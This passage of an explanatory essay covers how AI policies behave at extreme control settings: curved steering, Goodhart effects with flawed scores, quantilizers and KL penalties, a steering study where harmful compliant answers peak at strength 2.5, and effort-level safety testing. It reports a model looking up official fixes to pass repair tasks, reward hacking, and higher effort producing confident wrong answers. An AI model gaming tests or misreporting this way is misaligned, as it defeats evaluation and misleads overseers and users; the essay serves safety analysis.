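A better test is to change the path of the steering instead of its size. If the region of activations seen in training is curved, a straight push should leave it even when the target is an ordinary setting, while a curved path could stay inside. Some representations in language models are curved. For example, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, so the direction from Monday to Tuesday differs from the direction from Thursday to Friday.

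Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this on FLUX.1, a family of image generators. They described each attribute in five ordered levels, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily for hair. They generated pictures of every level from the same starting noise and recorded the activations at one block of the network. The middle levels didn't lie on the line between the ends. Between 40% and nearly 100% of the length of their displacement, usually more than 70%, was at right angles to that line.

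Their method, KANSteer, fits a curve through the levels. An encoder e(x) finds the position of an activation on the curve, and γ(z) gives the point on the curve at position z. To steer by α, the program moves along the curve and adds the resulting change:

x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

If the curve is a straight line, this reduces to adding a fixed vector times α.

With both methods fitted on all five levels, the line tended to keep hair straight and then switch suddenly to curly, while the curve passed through wavy hair. The FID, measured against the model's pictures from direct prompts, was 28.6 for the curve and 47.9 for the line. The curve also changed the rest of the picture slightly less, so a stronger push doesn't explain its lower FID. This is better evidence for the off-region account than a fitted decline, at least in image models, because the direction of the push mattered as well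 as its size.

They then fitted both methods on only the first three levels and steered towards all five. Directional CLIP measures whether the picture changes in the direction the text describes, and higher scores are better.

| Fitted on | Method | Directional CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five levels | Line | 0.108 | 47.9 |
| All five levels | Curve | 0.170 | 28.6 |
| First three levels | Line | 0.050 | 89.1 |
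| First three levels | Curve | 0.110 | 61.7 |

The curve extrapolated better than the line. When fitted only on straight to wavy hair, the curve could still produce curly and coily hair, while the line produced artefacts. But both methods did much worse when fitted without the last two levels. The curve's FID more than doubled, making it worse than that of a straight line fitted on all five levels.

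These scores appear to average over all five levels, including the three used for fitting, so the results on the two unseen levels alone are probably worse. Butt and colleagues also chose the strength for each level by checking which setting best matched that level's description on separate pictures. The test therefore shows that some setting produces coily hair, but not that a user could work out that setting from the first three levels.

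Within its fitted range, the curve γ combines flexible pieces with a simple base function, but beyond that range the flexible pieces disappear and every coordinate becomes a fixed multiple of the same base function. The path there is therefore straight, although it can point in a different direction from the ordinary steering line. If hair activations kept bending between curly and coily, KANSteer could not follow them.

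## Safety under extreme settings

A conditioned policy can fail at an unfamiliar setting by losing its competence, so that a robot falls over or a language model writes nonsense. It can also fail by competently doing something nobody wanted.

Most of the experiments so far measured loss of competence. RvS scored no better than random actions on one HalfCheetah log, image generators drew blobs instead of arrows, and strong steering made text less coherent. These results provide little evidence about the second danger, because a policy that can't act competently isn't achieving any outcome, wanted or unwanted.

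The clearest earlier example of the second danger is GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked up the official fix in far more software repair tasks at extra-high effort than at low effort. The model still functioned at the higher setting, but looking up the fixes defeated the purpose of the test.

### Asking for a high score when the score is flawed

The argument that extreme requests produce unwanted behaviour starts from imperfect measurement. Suppose a grading model gives each answer a score U, which is the answer's true value V plus an error X:

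U = V + X.

Another problem arises when a user asks a policy for answers with a very high score, U, and the answer earns that score, but the score is wrong. This differs from the problem of luck in the environment, where a high score is partly due to chance.

How much true value the user gets depends on the errors. If V and X are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero, the expected true value at a requested score u is

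u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²),

where σ_V² and σ_X² are the variances of the value and the error. With equal variances, a request for 6 gives an average true value of 3, because value and error contribute equally. If the error has four times the variance of the value, the same request gives 1.2. The user always gets less than the score suggests, but a higher request still gives more true value.

Errors with heavier tails change this. A Cauchy distribution has a single central peak, like a normal distribution, but extreme values are much more common. If half of the errors lie within 1 of zero, about one in fifty is larger than 30 in size. The table compares the two kinds of error, keeping V normal with a variance of 1.

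| Requested score | True value, normal errors | True value, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 15.00 | 0.07 |

With Cauchy errors, the average true value peaks at a requested score near 2.5 and then falls back towards zero, the average without selection. An error of 30 is uncommon, but a true value of 30 is practically impossible, so nearly every answer that scores 30 has a huge error and an ordinary true value.

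*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the general result. If value and error are independent and the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the value's, the gain in true value approaches zero as requests grow without limit. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential curve and value has no upper limit, true value keeps growing. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three forms of the effect. Selection keeps helping in the benign form, becomes useless in the weak form, and reduces true value in the strong form. In the Cauchy column, the change from helpful to harmful happens at about 2.5.

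These calculations assume that the policy reproduces the distribution of answers with the requested score. With normal errors and variances of 1, only about one answer in 90,000 scores 6 or more, so a real policy would probably have to extrapolate. It could then lose competence before the errors in the score had much effect.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured the problem in legal reasoning models whose training rewarded surface features of their answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the score averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. The pressure to raise the score came from training rather than a user's request, but the result shows that a model can keep raising a flawed score.

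### When the score and the value come apart

Independence is the weakest assumption in this argument. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that a score's errors usually have a cause, which may be present only in unusual situations. For example, smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people.

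Extreme settings can cause extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes outcomes out of the range where the score tracks the value it stands for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this with regressional Goodhart, in which ordinary noise inflates high scores, and relates the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal Goodhart may not appear under weak selection, so good results at moderate settings are little evidence of safety at extreme ones.

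*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model has three possible outputs:

| Output | How often the model gives it | Score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A policy that exactly matches the requested score will produce A for a request of 0.62 and C for a request of 0.64, so raising the request by 0.02 cuts acceptability from 0.9 to 0.4. The score looks reliable among the common outputs because the better one has the higher score. A check for extrapolation would not catch the request for 0.64, since it is within the range of recorded scores.

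Dependence between error and value can cause trouble even when the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Suppose the value V is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. As the required score rises, the expected value goes to 1, because the most likely way to reach a huge score is to combine a large error with the highest value that still allows errors. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* suggests that it goes to 0 instead. Either way, making the score more accurate for the best answers stops the gain from selection, which would have been unlimited if errors of the same size had affected every value equally.

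If errors are independent of value, extreme selection brings the average value back to its starting point but not below it. One critic of the post therefore objects to the word "catastrophic". The post's reply is that the word was meant as in "catastrophic forgetting", and that for a very capable system, even a random outcome could be a disaster. The average can fall below its starting point only if value and error are related, as in the example with three outputs.

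*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result it calls Goldilocks' law. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a flawed reward causes a catastrophe, unless people specify the reward in astronomical detail. But for any amount of detail, there is some flawed reward that improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The theorem supports moderate settings in principle, but it doesn't give developers a way to find the safe limit for a particular model.

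### Limiting how far selection can go

Quantilizers build such a limit into the selection rule. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises the proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people usually take. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction f, and picks from these at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

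A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction f of actions makes no action more than 1/f times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If one human action in 10,000 causes an accident, a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of human actions causes one at most 1 time in 1,000, however the score rates accidents. *Embedded Agency* states the limit in terms of error: if scores overestimate value by at most c on average in the trusted distribution, they overestimate it by at most c/f on average among the actions kept.

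Earlier sections compared Decision Transformer with a simple alternative, imitating the best 10% of logged runs, which is a quantilizer with f = 0.1. Developers can also approximate a quantilizer by sampling ten answers from a language model and keeping the best, since this makes no answer more than ten times as likely than under the model itself. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests using a base model, one not yet trained with reinforcement learning, if developers trust it to predict the safe distribution.

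In the example with three outputs, a quantilizer has these results:

| Share of outputs kept | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 50% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 10% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 4% | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| 2% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Moderate selection helps because it removes B. Stricter selection increasingly favours C, yet the average score rises with each row of the table. A developer who could measure only the score would choose the last row. *Embedded Agency* objects that f is a knob that appears to improve performance while increasing risk, and that the failure may come suddenly.

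Another difficulty is that someone has to supply the trusted distribution and estimate its average error. The distribution must also contain good actions, because a quantilizer cannot choose an action that has zero probability. If every high-scoring action is harmful, keeping the top tenth selects harmful actions. A method that stays close to the data may be little help to a user who wants a result better than any in the data.

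Repeated choices also weaken a quantilizer's limit on how much more likely it can make an action. With f = 0.1, the limit is a factor of 10 per step, so choosing separately at each of three steps can make a particular three-step plan 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing whole plans at once avoids this multiplication but makes the search harder.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee also needs an upper limit on benefits that the score leaves out. Suppose half the demonstrations have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100. These effects average to zero, but a quantilizer that keeps half the demonstrations might keep only the costly ones. If both benefits and costs are unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that this last case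 is the realistic one for general autonomous tasks, where actions can have enormous consequences, good or bad.

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, and the policy trained to maximise that score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer was also clearly better than imitation for the hopping robot, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied, so the theory did not predict where the method would be most useful.

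*Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the systems it builds as restrained as itself. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand decisions to a maximiser if doing so has a very low probability under the trusted distribution. That answer depends on the probability being very low for every such action, including disguised ones.

A more familiar restraint is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this penalty can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Suppose training raises the probability of one output from one in a billion to 1%. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, but if that output is wrongly scored at a million, the average score rises by 10,000. A quantilizer with f = 0.1 could raise the output's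 probability to at most one in 100 million. Chi-squared divergence, another measure of change, would be about 100,000 in this example. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors showing that limiting this divergence can also limit the gap between score and value. Like quantilizers, this method is useful mainly when the original model is already capable.

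### Where misaligned answers peak

Steering lets researchers measure both dangers on one response curve. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to the language model Qwen3.5-27B and varied the strength of a steering vector that made it more likely to comply. Other language models judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was coherent, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was both.

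| Steering strength | Harmful and coherent answers | Share of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 27 | 8.6% |
| 2.5 | 117 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 40 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

All 313 answers were coherent at strength 1, but only 20.1% were at strength 3 and 1.3% at strength 5. Testing only strengths 1 and 5 would reveal one misaligned answer among 626 and miss a setting where more than a third of the answers count as misaligned.

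The rate is the share of answers that are coherent multiplied by the share of coherent answers that are harmful. It is low at low strengths because few coherent answers are harmful, and low at high strengths because few answers are coherent. At strength 1, all answers were coherent and 0.3% were harmful. At strength 3, 63 answers were coherent and 40 of those (63%) were harmful. The fall in the rate from 37.4% to 12.8% therefore does not mean that the model was becoming safe again, as Cao and colleagues also stress. At strength 5, only four answers were coherent, which is too few to estimate the share of coherent answers that are harmful.

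The highest measured rate is at 2.5, but only five strengths were tested, so the true peak could be elsewhere between 2 and 3. When Cao and colleagues added vectors at other layers, the number of misaligned answers at strength 3 ranged from 1 to 105, so a strength that is safe for one vector or layer may not be safe for another. The threshold for harm was also low. Any answer that the judge rated above the minimum counted, so the 37.4% rate does not measure how many answers would be useful to someone planning harm.

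In an earlier OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared steering directions at the highest strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. This is a fair comparison, because a direction applied strongly enough to ruin the text could otherwise seem to have little effect on behaviour.

The rule is less suitable for finding the worst case. It would exclude strength 3 in the table above, where most answers were incoherent but one in eight was both harmful and coherent. Misalignment can peak after coherence has begun to fall, and a user who can ask again needs only one coherent harmful answer. A safety test should report the harmful share and the coherent share separately at every strength tested.

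### Whether most failures are harmless

One view is that extreme settings mostly produce harmless failures. Doing something harmful well usually takes many correct steps, and leaving the training range tends to damage the abilities those steps need. The user can also see that the output is nonsense and turn the control down. This view fits the evidence from far beyond the range, where text at steering strength 5 is almost all incoherent and image generators produce malformed shapes.

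The dangerous settings can be the ones between normal behaviour and collapse. In the steering test, the worst measured strength was half the strength at which the text had almost entirely broken down. Knowing that the model breaks down at extreme strengths is therefore of little use to someone who sets the strength to 2.5.

Collapse can also be hard to see. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) describes generators that turn invalid conditions into plausible outputs. It cites a version of FourCastNet, a weather model, trained without any Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones. Given the conditions for a Category 5 storm, the model predicted mild weather. Its response curve levelled off at familiar behaviour, which earlier sections treated as the better kind of failure, but for a storm warning this could be worse than an obviously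 garbled forecast.

The case for harmless collapse is also weaker for models trained by reinforcement learning to score well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that large models that reward hack, meaning they raise a flawed score at the expense of the real goal, usually learn to look good under evaluation rather than collapse completely. The top value of a control such as an effort setting can be part of training, so there is little reason to expect the model to collapse at that value.

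Much of the evidence for collapse comes from small models that learned by imitation, or from controls added after training. It is reasonable to expect collapse from a steering vector at ten times its usual strength, but not from a capable agent at maximum effort.

### Settings that safety tests cover

Users of current language models can choose among several such settings. OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-6 Astra* lists five reasoning efforts for the related model GPT-6.1 Sol: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Medium is the default, and a safety result at that effort covers only one of the five settings.

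Some developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, give results by effort level. Anthropic's card for *Claude Fable 5* originally reported that the model did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business. Anthropic corrected the card in June 2026 to say that the model did best at high effort. Testing only at the top setting can therefore underestimate what a model can do.

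A model's honesty can also change with its effort setting. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, that higher effort can improve answers but often turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer. A user who raises the effort for reliability could therefore get a more confident mistake.

These examples concern capability and accuracy, and neither shows how often a model takes harmful actions at each effort level. Developers have sometimes relied on safety results from one setting to assess another. OpenAI did not repeat most safety tests for GPT-5's pro setting, which uses extra computation in parallel, because it considered the standard thinking model's results strong proxies. It did repeat the tests of biological capabilities, because extra computation could raise performance and the model was already near a risk threshold. That reasoning is sensible,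 and it also applies to unwanted behaviour if more computation makes shortcuts easier to find.

The system prompt is another condition besides effort. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the developer interface without a system prompt. Developers can use the model without those instructions, so tests with the prompt don't cover every way the model is used.

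The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model to adjust its refusals, so that it can be more conservative with users flagged as high risk. This makes refusal a conditioned behaviour, and its response curve needs testing like any other, including in combination with high effort. The card also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. "Settings" here means situations in general, but the warning applies equally to control settings.

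Even at a single setting, the sample size limits how low a failure rate a test can rule out. A model that fails about 1% of the time could still show no failures in 313 attempts, and at that rate a widely used model would fail thousands of times a day.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is clamping, mentioned earlier for target returns, which replaces a request outside an approved range with the nearest approved value. If the approved range ends at 100, the highest value seen in training, a request for 10,000 becomes 100. Clamping also prevents any useful extrapolation beyond that range, and users may not know that the system has changed their request unless it tells them.

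Clamping each control separately still allows untrained combinations, because each value can be within its own range. Clamping to the nearest trained combination prevents this, but it may change a setting the user cared about. With the L-shaped training set from the first section, a request for formality 8 and length 8 would keep one setting and lose the other entirely.

Developers have to set the allowed range of a control added after training by testing it, because clamping the control to its trained range would turn it off. Clamping does not protect against a dangerous setting inside the approved range. For example, developers who tested only strengths 1 and 5 would miss a danger at 2.5.

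Testing the whole range finds such peaks, but the number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of controls. For one steering vector, testing strengths from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25 would take 17 runs of the 313 requests, or 5,321 answers. Six controls with five levels each have 15,625 combinations, which would take almost five million answers. Developers can reduce the number of runs by starting with a coarse grid and adding points where behaviour changes fast, although they may still miss a narrow peak between points. They can also offer five named effort levels instead of a scale from 1 to 100, which lets them test every level.

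Training on corners brings the riskiest combinations of settings into the training range. For each corner, someone has to know what good behaviour looks like and supply examples or a reward for it. Some corners may deserve more attention than others, since users probably set every control to its maximum more often than they choose most other corners.

This defence can also replace one danger with the other. Good demonstrations at a corner teach the policy both to stay competent and to do what its developers want, but a flawed reward there may teach only competence. The policy then becomes better at raising a score that no longer reflects the goal. Conservative training, which teaches a policy to level off under extreme requests, avoids some of this risk but gives up the extra performance.

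### Flagging conditions outside the range

Tsakonas and colleagues propose Diverging Flows, a generator that produces a warning score along with its output. It builds on flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into a finished output by moving it along a path. The network sets the velocity at each moment, and for valid conditions the path is close to a straight line.

An ordinary flow model gives little sign that a condition is unfamiliar, because its velocity changes smoothly with the condition. A condition slightly outside the training range therefore produces a path almost as straight as one inside it. Diverging Flows trains the model to break this smoothness. During training, the program searches for small changes to valid conditions that disturb the velocity most. It treats the changed conditions as invalid and adds a penalty unless their velocities differ from the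 straight path by a set margin in both size and direction. Beyond that margin the penalty is zero, so training does not push the velocities to grow without limit.

At test time, the program compares the path with a straight line between its own two ends. If the path starts at x₀ and finishes at x₁, the line at time t is at

(1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁,

and the warning score is the average distance between the path and this line. Suppose a path runs from 0 to 10 in four steps. If it passes through 2.4, 5.1 and 7.6, it is never more than 0.1 from the line, and its score is 0.06. If it passes through 7, 2 and 9, its score is 1.8. The program can then withhold the second output or hand the case to another system, such as a physics-based weather model.

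Tsakonas and colleagues report effective detection on synthetic data, image style transfer and temperature forecasts, with no loss of predictive accuracy and no noticeable slowdown in generation. Computing the score requires no second model, because the generator already computes the path. The extra work is mainly in training, which has to search for invalid conditions and balance two extra penalties against accuracy.

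The hard part is choosing the invalid conditions. If a valid condition is changed too little, the result may still be valid, and the model learns to reject requests it could have handled. For example, if the trained effort levels are 25, 50, 75 and 100, a careless search could mark 37 as invalid, and the model could lose useful interpolation between the trained levels. The training examples also lie near the edge of the valid range, so a high score far from that range again depends on extrapolation.

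A familiar setting can also produce unwanted behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official fix at an effort level that OpenAI offers to every user, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar settings would not have raised an alarm.
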